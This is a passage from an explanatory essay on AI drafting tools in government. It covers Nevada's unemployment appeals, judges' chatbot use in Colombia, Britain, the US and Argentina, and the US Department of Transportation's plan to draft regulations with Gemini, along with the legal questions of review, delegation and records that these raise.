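DETR's best argument is that delay itself is harmful. People who have lost their jobs may fall behind on rent while they wait for a ruling, and a correct decision that comes a year late does not undo an eviction. DETR also had staff shortages in 2024, and Stanfield argues that the state could not solve the problem simply by hiring more referees, because the job requires such specialised legal knowledge. The backlog has gone, but another recession could bring it back. During the pandemic, weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000.

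According to the award entry, the tool also makes rulings more consistent and lets referees concentrate on interpreting the law and judging whether witnesses are credible. But the tool retrieves earlier decisions, so if referees have long misread a rule, its drafts may repeat the error more consistently than the referees did.

Neal objects that claimants don't have to consent before their appeals go through the system. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, adds that they cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether DETR will even tell them. DETR could do so with one sentence in the decision letter. Claimants who knew that a language model had drafted their rulings would have a reason to check them for things they never said. If the drafts are bad, an opt-out protects only the claimants who use it, and it is harder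 to justify if the drafts are good.

According to Driscoll, federal guidance from the Biden administration would have presumed that a system like this affected people's rights, and so would have required notice and a way to appeal. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in January 2025. Neal's attempt to regulate AI failed that year, and legislators plan to consider a new bill on government use of AI in the session beginning in February 2027.

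Other critics worry that referees will become less likely to catch errors over time. Driscoll points out that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts knows they are holding up a process designed for speed. Senator Skip Daly expects the change to be gradual: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If he is right, a catch rate measured in the first month would overstate the share of errors referees catch in the second year.

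### Writing down a view before the draft arrives

DETR could guard against this by having referees record a provisional view at the end of each hearing, before the draft exists. In the cleaner's case, the referee might note that she believed the cleaner about the telephone call, that the absences were therefore not misconduct, and that she expected to grant the benefit. If the draft denied the benefit, she would need a reason to change the conclusion she had already reached herself.

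Nevada is well placed to do this because the referee has just heard the witnesses and could question them about anything that seemed doubtful, while the tool has only their words. A witness's behavior is a weak guide to honesty, but the referee at least knows which answers she found convincing and why.

Such a note would take perhaps ten minutes, far less than rereading the transcript, and DETR could reserve full rereading for appeals where the note and the draft differ. If referees and drafts were each wrong in 10% of cases, independently, and every appeal had only two possible outcomes, they would differ in 18% of appeals and both be wrong in 1%. If rereading always settled the differences correctly, only that 1% of rulings would be wrong. An hour's rereading in 18% of appeals averages about 11 minutes per appeal. Including the draft, the note and a 20-minute review, each appeal would take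 an average of 46 minutes instead of three hours, close to the 75% saving DETR has claimed.

Real results would be worse, because the same misleading document can fool both a referee and a language model. A referee may also become attached to her first impression and dismiss a draft that cites a rule she overlooked. To limit that risk, she could commit herself only on the facts at first, and decide the law after seeing what the system retrieved. Experiments can test whether people decide better when they commit themselves before seeing advice. In the simplest appeals, writing the note would take almost as long as writing the whole ruling, so referees might as well write those rulings themselves.

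## Judges who used chatbots to reason or write

If a Nevada referee wrote down her view before opening a draft, she could later show that she had formed it beforehand. Judges who consult chatbots rarely leave such a record, so other courts have had to work out how much a judge had decided before using the chatbot.

### Colombia: four questions to ChatGPT

In January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled that a health insurer could not charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. He copied into the ruling four questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined his use of the chatbot.

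The boy, whom the court calls Emilio, lived in Cartagena with his mother, who was in extreme poverty. She had filed a *tutela*, a fast-track claim to protect fundamental rights, asking that the insurer waive the fees and pay for transport to his therapy. A first judge granted both requests in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

The appeal judge asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers leaned in the mother's favour. He wrote that he was using the answers to "extend the arguments" for a decision he had already adopted, and to save time on drafting.

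The Constitutional Court held that the judge had made the decision himself, so the ruling was valid. His written reasons began with his conclusion, cited the relevant parts of the constitution and a 2016 precedent with very similar facts, and then found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's lack of money. He introduced ChatGPT only after that, and he testified that he had reached his decision before using it.

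The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence that ChatGPT did not determine the decision, because a judge who consulted it first could arrange them the same way. His testimony has the same limits as that of the judge in Loomis, who said the risk score had made no difference. It is better evidence that another judge had already reached the same result without ChatGPT and that precedent supported that result. In a close case without precedent, the order of the paragraphs would prove much less.

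The court still found that he had misused the tool. ChatGPT had told him that the exemption came from Law 1753 of 2015, which is actually a national development plan. In March 2024, three members of the court's staff put his questions to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate accounts. One repeated his wording and was told that exemptions vary by country. Another first said he was a Colombian labour judge, and ChatGPT replied that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. Neither got the plain "yes" that the appeal judge had received a year earlier.

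The court held that copying out the questions and answers was only partly transparent, because the answers depended so much on context. A judge should also tell the parties about the tool, explain its limits and why it was needed, and show what part its output played in the decision. The appeal judge did protect the boy's privacy by entering no personal details.

The court allowed judges to use AI for administration, managing documents, and correcting and summarising text, but not to replace their own reasoning when they interpret facts, weigh evidence, give reasons or decide. Under the ruling, they may ask a general chatbot a descriptive question, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but not how to resolve a case. The appeal judge's second question, whether courts should grant such claims, was of the kind not allowed. The court also worried that checking a chatbot's answers could take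 more time than the chatbot saved.

Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to issue guidelines on AI use within four months. The council sent the ruling to judicial staff across the country with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) and adopted guidelines that December.

### A British tax judge and his summaries

The Colombian judge asked AI for help after he had finished his reasoning. Christopher McNall, a British judge, used it much earlier in his work but asked it for less. His decision in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber)'s *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) appears to be the first published British ruling in which a judge says he used AI, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*.

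Eleven taxpayers were disputing about £15 million in tax with HMRC, Britain's tax authority, and wanted it to hand over more documents. Judge McNall decided their request without a hearing. He used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that keeps judges' data private, mainly to summarise the case documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research.

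McNall thought the case suited this approach because both sides had argued entirely in writing. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He relied on official guidance that permits judges to use AI, and on an earlier ruling that a decision, read fairly, must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgement. He wrote that he had weighed the arguments and framed the order himself, and that he was responsible for the result.

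The order supports him to some extent, because it matches neither side's request. McNall narrowed the correspondence that HMRC had to disclose, but required it to include letters that hurt its own case, which is not usually required. He refused the request for HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities. He also worked through five possible reasons why HMRC had not relied on some of its own letters. A language model could have written any of this, but the parties can at least check each step against their submissions.

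Checking that a summary is accurate does not reveal what it leaves out, which is also a problem with the British asylum tools. The risk was smaller here because McNall lists the five sets of submissions he considered, and both sides had barristers who would notice if the decision ignored an argument. But the taxpayers and HMRC apparently learned about the AI only from the decision itself, when they could only seek permission to appeal.

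### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about a question he had not settled. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), his court, the Eleventh Circuit, had to decide whether an insurer had to defend James Snell in a lawsuit. A family had sued Snell after a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it.

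American judges usually give a word like "landscaping" its ordinary meaning, and often look for it in dictionaries. Judge Newsom found that dictionaries differed on whether landscaping had to involve plants or serve a decorative purpose. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it was not landscaping, but he could not say why. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, and got the answer that it could.

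The court decided the case on other grounds, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment. Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, about his experiment. He argued that language models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, cost little to use, and can be more transparent than dictionaries if judges publish their questions and the answers. He proposed using them only as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other methods, in a passage quoted in AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*.

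Newsom consulted chatbots again in *United States v. Deleon*, an armed robbery case. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide whether Deleon had "physically restrained" a victim, which would lengthen his sentence. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for its ordinary meaning, and the 30 answers consistently described force applied through the body or an object, such as handcuffs. This suggested that threatening someone with a gun was not enough. But his court's earlier rulings had held that it was, and he had to follow them, although he thought them wrong.

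In both cases the chatbots' answers favoured the losing side, and the law did not allow Newsom to act on them. The two opinions show how a judge might use the method, but not what happens when the outcome of a case depends on it.

Newsom notes that models can invent facts, but he thinks this matters less for the general meaning of a word than for a question with one specific answer. He also notes that they may under-represent people who write little online, such as those in poor or rural areas. He suspects that asking directly about the trampoline was a mistake. In Colombia's terms, asking what "landscaping" means is a descriptive question, while asking whether this trampoline counts as landscaping comes close to asking the model to decide the case.

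It is also unclear how much new evidence a chatbot's answer adds. ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering "the visible features of an area of land". Snell's lawyers had already quoted a Wikipedia definition that used the same words. ChatGPT may have drawn on thousands of ordinary uses of the word or rephrased a source already in the court file. Newsom could not tell which, because nobody can easily trace an answer to particular training data.

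Repeating a question does not solve this. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so asking ten times shows how consistent a model's answer is, but not whether ordinary people would agree with it. Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gave a substantially different definition a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten answers (0.75¹⁰). Small changes in wording may matter more than repetition, since *Not ready for the bench* found that the format of a legal question could reverse a model's answer.

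A survey of ordinary people would be better evidence of how they use a word, but Newsom considers surveys impractical for most cases. If he is right, a judge has to compare the chatbot with a dictionary, whose editors also make choices that readers cannot see. A judge could reduce the risk of picking a convenient answer by sending the proposed questions to both sides before putting them to the chatbot. Newsom's published questions and answers let others repeat his experiment, but he released them only after the parties had finished arguing.

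### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

Newsom and McNall both chose to disclose their use of AI. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued orders containing AI errors without disclosing that AI had been used. They withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

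MeriTalk reported that Wingate's order, in a case involving a teachers' association, named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a law and cited statements from four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Neals's order attributed made-up quotations to earlier cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* traced both sets of errors to staff. A law student working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting.

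Wingate described Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). He said that the clerk had used it to pull together information already on file, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake before the usual review. This explains how the errors were published, but not what he had decided for himself by then. American judges have long relied on clerks to write first drafts. When a clerk uses a chatbot for part of that work, the judge may review the draft without knowing that a chatbot helped write it.

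Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to both judges to ask about AI. In October 2025 he published their replies in the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, which describes the changes they had made. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each case it cites.

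Printing the cases would expose an invented precedent, but MeriTalk lists none among the errors in Wingate's order. To catch the errors it does list, the second reviewer would have to compare the draft with the list of parties, the text of the law and the evidence on file. Neals's ban more directly addresses what went wrong in his chambers, but it depends on staff obeying it, and a reviewer cannot reliably tell from a fluent draft whether they did.

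Grassley also complained about secrecy. He asked both judges to put the original orders back on the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he was "troubled" that Wingate had not properly addressed the defendants' request to preserve the record and correct the inaccuracies. Grassley contrasted this with the treatment of a lawyer whose brief cited nonexistent cases and who had to explain under oath how it happened.

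### A conviction annulled in Argentina

In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's message to him in his judgment. The message described the text as a re-edited version of point IV, without citations and ready to copy and paste.

The message is ambiguous. "Re-edited" suggests that the chatbot had reworked existing text, so the judge might have written his own reasons and asked only for better prose. Colombia's Constitutional Court allows judges to use AI to correct text. But this judge might equally have let the chatbot write that part of the judgment and then asked for another version. The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge because it could not tell how much of the reasoning was his, and a defendant is entitled to a judge's own reasons for convicting him.

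The Colombian ruling stood because readers could identify the text from ChatGPT and the judge's reasons were complete without it. In the Chubut case, nobody outside the judge's office knew which words were AI-generated. The table compares what each authority treated as the fault.

| Authority | False content | Secrecy | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's Constitutional Court | ChatGPT named the wrong law, but the result did not rest on it | The judge disclosed his use of AI but explained too little | None, because he had already decided |
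| Senator Grassley, on the two US orders | The main complaint | The original orders should be back on the public record | Staff relied too much on AI |
| Appeal court in Chubut | Not the reason for the annulment | The judge had not said how he used AI | The main complaint, since the reasons might not be his |

The remedy depends on the fault. A judge can correct false content by withdrawing an order and issuing an accurate one, as happened in the United States. Accurate text would not have saved the Chubut conviction, because the fault there was delegation. A rule against delegation is much harder to enforce than one against errors. Anyone can check whether a quotation exists, but the Chubut judge's use of AI came to light only because he failed to delete one sentence.

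### "Cyborg justice" and the development of the law

In a 2019 essay, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the law might suffer even if every judge disclosed AI use and checked the output. She uses "cyborg justice" for systems in which people and machines judge together. These systems are supposed to combine the strengths of both, but she warns that they might combine their weaknesses, with judges trusting the machine too much or too little.

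Crootof's main concern is that judges' use of AI over many cases could make the law harder to change, which she calls *technological-legal lock-in*. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, judges develop the law partly by departing from older rulings, or distinguishing them, when circumstances or values change. Software that learns from past rulings tends to suggest what judges have usually done. If judges mostly accept its suggestions, their new rulings resemble the old ones and may in turn become training data. This can happen even if each judge has good reason to accept the suggestion in an individual case.

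Suppose an outdated rule comes up in 1,000 cases a year, 20 judges would normally question it, and one in ten of those challenges persuades a higher court to change it. The rule would face about two successful challenges a year. If AI drafts led three-quarters of those 20 judges to apply the rule without questioning it, it would face about one every two years. No litigant could point to an error, because the judges who applied the rule would have applied it correctly.

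In Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent far more closely than experienced judges did. Two civil society groups argued to Colombia's Corte Constitucional that a system built on historical data leaves no room for innovation. They added that it might favour American or European case law because there is more of it online, so a Colombian judge who used it might follow foreign habits as well as past Colombian ones.

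But in Newsom's robbery case, the chatbots' definitions gave him a further argument for overturning his court's precedents. This may be because he asked how people use a phrase rather than how courts had ruled. A research tool that searched his court's earlier rulings would probably have reported, correctly, that a gun was enough.

Crootof was also writing before chatbots were in common use, when it was natural to imagine legal rules fixed in code. Language models change often, so the law might drift with them instead of staying fixed. The Colombian court asked ChatGPT the same questions about a year apart and got different answers, although no legislature or court had directed the change. Courts could look for either effect by tracking how often judges depart from precedent before and after they adopt a tool.

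### Court rules and the number of judges using AI

Court systems now have rules that deal with some of these faults, though the rules differ on how much a judge must disclose. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued on 31 July 2025, permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI but does not require disclosure. Senator Grassley asked the courts for formal rules in a speech reported in the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

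Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It lets judges use generative AI as an aid, keeps them fully responsible for the decision, and lets them choose whether to mention the AI in the text. But the court's own system must automatically record that they used it. Under that rule, an inspector could find out that a judge like the one in Chubut had used a chatbot even if he had deleted the message. A defendant still couldn't tell from reading the judgment, and the system wouldn't record the use of a chatbot on the judge's own phone.

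China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and may choose not to use it. The opinion is firmer than the recital on courts in the EU's AI Act. But a judge who signs a draft without reading it could still claim to have used it as a reference, so enforcing the rule would require the kind of evidence that the Chubut court lacked.

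UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025 that likewise treat AI as a support for judges and not a replacement. A UNESCO survey published in 2024 suggests why the agency thought them necessary. Of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

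Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they do not show how many judges use AI, because the survey combined judges with other professions and people chose whether to take part. They also do not distinguish judges who ask for a summary from those who ask for a verdict. Brazil's automatic records could give a better count if the courts publish them and note what each judge asked the AI to do.

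## Regulations drafted by AI at the US Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) plans to have Google's Gemini do most of the writing of its regulations, which cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. A federal regulation binds everyone it covers, often for decades, while a judge's reliance on a chatbot affects only the parties to one case, at least at first.

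### How an American agency makes a rule

Congress often passes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details by rulemaking. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes the usual steps under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public (sometimes hundreds of thousands), and then issues a final rule with a detailed justification. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before they come out.

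People and companies that a rule harms can challenge it in court, and judges must set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule fails that test if, for example, the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

All this takes time. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), changing one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble, the part of the document that explains and justifies the rule.

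### A draft in 20 minutes

In January 2026, ProPublica reported on DOT's plan to use AI to draft regulations, citing department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

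Staff also remembered the presenter calling most of the text in preambles "word salad". He showed little concern about invented content, since employees would check the output. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread the machine's work.

In January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone."

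At 500 words a page, a 200-page preamble has 100,000 words. An official who reads 250 words a minute needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read it once, 20 times as long as Gemini would take to write it, and much longer to check its sources. Thirty days is enough for that if the department has the staff. But since President Trump returned to office, it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net of new hiring, including more than 100 lawyers.

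Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Zerzan had called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing. Three months earlier, in its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025), DOT had acknowledged a gap in the core technical capabilities it needed to carry out its AI strategy at scale.

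### DOGE's tool for deleting rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had already proposed using AI to cut half of all federal regulations. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that in summer 2025 DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). SweetREX would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

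The instructions made it harder to object to a deletion than to accept one. Elimination was the "default case," and staff who objected were told to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. An employee with hundreds of rows to review could accept a deletion by doing nothing. This default may also cause legal trouble because, as Ascher points out, an agency may not fully prejudge important questions before it hears from the public.

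DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. Its presentation estimated that analysing and reviewing 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for people. But 36 hours is 1.3 seconds per comment, so the estimate for people assumed that nobody would read most of the comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions were "wildly incorrect".

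Accounts differ on how much anyone used the tool. *FAR from the APA*, a post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, says DOGE had used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and reportedly to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (October 2026) says it is unclear whether HUD ever used it. Both may be right if DOGE ran the analysis and HUD did nothing with the results. Another Notice & Comment post observed that the large number of rules DOGE had expected to send for White House review had yet to appear.

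### What has changed since January 2026

When ProPublica published its report, DOT had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not published it. It is unclear whether DOT has published the rule since, and no court appears to have ruled on a DOT regulation drafted by AI.

A DOT order dated 26 August 2026 now requires a "qualified and responsible" employee to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The order sets no minimum review time and does not define what validation involves. The word "final" may also exclude proposed rules, which are not usually final actions in administrative law, even though an agency first chooses its definitions and numbers in the proposal.

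DOT also uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

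### How a draft makes policy

Suppose a DOT official asks Gemini to draft a rule requiring railroads to stop a freight train when a trackside detector finds an overheated wheel bearing, which could fail and derail the train. The draft defines "overheated" as 100°C above the air temperature, a number the official never asked for. Gemini may have taken it from one railroad's manual, but the preamble describes it as "consistent with industry practice".

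The table illustrates the choice with invented figures. In this example, 50 bearings a year would fail without a rule, and each stop costs a railroad $5,000. The last three columns give the combined cost of the stops and the remaining failures, in millions of dollars, for three views of how much harm a failure does.

| Threshold | Stops a year | Failures left | Total if a failure costs $1m | If $4m | If $10m |
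|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 9,000 | 2 | 47 | 53 | 65 |
| 80°C | 3,000 | 6 | 21 | 39 | 75 |
| 100°C | 1,000 | 15 | 20 | 65 | 155 |

Of these three thresholds, 100°C is cheapest only if a failure costs less than about $1.1 million. At $4 million the cheapest is 80°C, and at $10 million it is 60°C. Engineers can estimate the numbers of stops and failures, but somebody has to decide how much a death, an evacuation or a poisoned river should count. By leaving the number in the draft, the official has accepted an answer to that question, perhaps unknowingly.

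Other parts of the document also involve choices. If the draft defines "train" as one carrying toxic chemicals, a grain train with a burning bearing may keep going on the same track. If the preamble compares a 100°C limit only with having no rule, nobody has considered 80°C. And if a retired inspector comments that bearings fail quickly above 80°C, Gemini may draft a reply saying that the department has carefully considered this concern, which would be false unless an official then considered it.

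A proofreader would find nothing wrong, because the threshold is the same on every page. The comment period offers some protection, since the proposal states the threshold and a safety group could object to it. But the railroads have the best data on bearings and little reason to ask for a threshold that would stop trains more often. DOT could avoid the problem by telling Gemini to leave the threshold blank and list the options. That would save nearly as much writing, and an official would have to choose the threshold.

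### Would a court accept it?

American courts have long let agencies use computer models in rulemaking, but they insist, in a passage Ascher quotes, that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher argues that an agency cannot meet its duties to weigh the evidence and answer comments if it only rubber-stamps or proofreads a language model's output. Officials would have to confirm the reasoning independently, which might take as much human work as writing an ordinary rule. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. If courts accept them, DOT will lose much of the time it hopes to save.

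DOT could reply that courts review the reasons an agency gives and, as Goodwin and Salem acknowledge, are reluctant to examine officials' thinking. On that view, a rule with a sound preamble is lawful whoever wrote it. Canada's Federal Court took a similar approach when it upheld a visa refusal because the stated reasons were reasonable. The bearing rule might be upheld if railroads do in fact use 100°C and no commenter proposed a lower temperature.

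The deeper problem, according to Goodwin and Salem, is that a model might give weight to something Congress did not allow the agency to consider, and the agency would then unknowingly rely on it. They want agencies to obtain information about how a model was trained, but the purchasing rules for commercial software give agencies little power to demand it. Training data would only partly solve the problem, since it shows what a model could have absorbed but not why it wrote 100°C. An official who worked out the threshold from the evidence could better explain it to the court.

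Some errors, such as invented citations, are much easier to prove. In September 2026 a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, blocked new conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). The health department's grant notices cited seven articles. Two appeared to be invented, and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* reports that he also found the department had given no explanation or evidence for requiring abstinence-only strategies everywhere.

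The notices were not regulations, and the order is temporary, but Cooper applied the same test of arbitrariness that a DOT rule would face. The plaintiffs could win without proving that anyone had used AI, because anybody could look up the articles. A threshold that enters a rule unnoticed, with a plausible reason attached, leaves no such evidence. An agency also cannot expect to escape responsibility by blaming the software. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that a court rejected that defence in the dispute over humanities grants.

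### "Regulating by Robot" and the limits on delegation

Even when an agency explains a rule well, there is still the question of whether it may legally leave a choice to software. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that existing American law can allow this. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let an agency make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that machine learning can meet this requirement because officials have to give a learning algorithm a precisely stated objective. They saw such an algorithm as closer to a measuring instrument than to an official exercising power.

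That argument applies to the bearing rule if an official decides that a failure costs $4 million and asks software for the cheapest threshold. The software calculates 80°C, but the official has made the value choice. The argument applies poorly to DOT's demonstration, because someone who types in a topic and asks for a rule has specified no objective, so nobody can say what the resulting threshold is supposed to achieve. Coglianese and Lehr wrote years before language models could draft a whole proposal from a few keywords.

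A lawsuit on this ground would still be hard to win. The official who signs the rule has the legal authority to issue it, and Caputo notes that the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive strict limits on what Congress can delegate. A challenger would probably have a better chance attacking the explanation for the 100°C threshold.

### Are prompts public records?

A challenger would want to see the prompts and drafts to learn whether an official chose 100°C or just left it in. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests asking for them during the comment period, along with the name of the product and how staff checked its output. The APA already requires agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and to explain the assumptions in their computer models. Ascher concedes that these requirements may not cover every use of AI, but thinks an agency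 would probably have to give a reasoned reply to a comment requesting this information.

The other route is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers material that an agency created or obtained and still controls, according to the National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*. An appeals court has held that automatically generated browser histories were not covered because the agencies had not used or filed them. A conversation in which an employee has Gemini draft a rule is more likely to be covered, especially if she emails the result to a colleague. No federal appeals court has ruled on such conversations.

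Even if a prompt is an agency record, FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations that precede a decision. WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* reported in July 2026 that HUD had extended this exemption to AI, withholding more than 100 documents about how DOGE used AI to find regulations to change or remove. HUD claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" were privileged. Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD cited no precedent and that its theory could hide nearly every policy from scrutiny.

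There is a case for protecting some prompts. An employee who asks Gemini for the best arguments against her boss's threshold is thinking aloud, and she might not do it if a newspaper could print the conversation. The case for protecting Gemini's answers is weaker, because Gemini will not give less candid advice if somebody may publish it. A Pennsylvania records office made a different distinction in January 2026. It treated some unshared ChatGPT conversations as personal working papers, but did not let the governor's office use that reason to withhold every conversation that staff had shared or reviewed in a pilot.

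The legal group Democracy Forward has sued HUD and three other agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), to obtain the inputs, outputs and staff instructions involved in using AI on regulations. In January 2026, the agencies denied every allegation they did not specifically admit (OPM, 2026).

DOT's records of AI use may be deleted before anyone can argue about them. Under the department's order, prompts and outputs from generative AI are deleted after seven days. Employees must first move any official records to an approved system, so whether a prompt survives depends largely on whether they recognise that it is worth keeping. On Zerzan's 30-day schedule, a prompt from the first day would be deleted about three weeks before the draft reached the White House, unless someone had saved it. The public would see the proposal even later. Canada's immigration department creates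 a similar gap in its records by deleting Chinook's working notes every day.

### Using AI to scrutinise agencies

Caputo thinks AI could make agencies easier to oversee. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to regulate complex technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring more records and procedure, which has made government slower and, in time, harder to understand. He calls the missing quality *scrutability*. A decision is scrutable if outsiders can understand its reasons and trade-offs and tell who is responsible for it.

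AI could make that understanding easier to reach by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. A safety group might ask a model to list every number in the bearing proposal with the evidence for each. The only evidence listed for 100°C would be a phrase about industry practice. Used this way, AI clarifies a contested value choice, in this case how much weight to give a derailment, while officials still make and defend that choice. If a model recommended a threshold, it would be making the choice for officials unless they reconsidered it themselves.

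Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would join the official record and document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and version of each system.
- A *material-model-change trigger* would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, so that the agency has to follow a new procedure.
- Under *deference to audit*, courts would rely less on an agency's expertise and more on evidence that it had audited its AI against set standards.

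These ideas suit software that makes the same kind of decision many times, because an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of cases. They help less with a single regulation. Even if an audit found that 97% of Gemini's drafts were sound, a judge might still not know whether 100°C is justified. The dossier would identify the version of Gemini that DOT used, but it might not include what the official typed. Parts of it could also be blank if purchasing rules let Google withhold the information. The task would be large, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo is unsure whether agencies and courts could do it well.

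### Drafting tools in parliaments

Parliaments are adopting AI too, mostly for narrower tasks than the one DOT plans. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several of these tools. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible attempts to obstruct a bill. The lower house has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. These tools process text that people have already written, so the main danger is that staff miss a difference. For example, a tool could group two amendments to a rail safety bill as near-duplicates because they are identical except for a temperature, 80°C in one and 100°C in the other.

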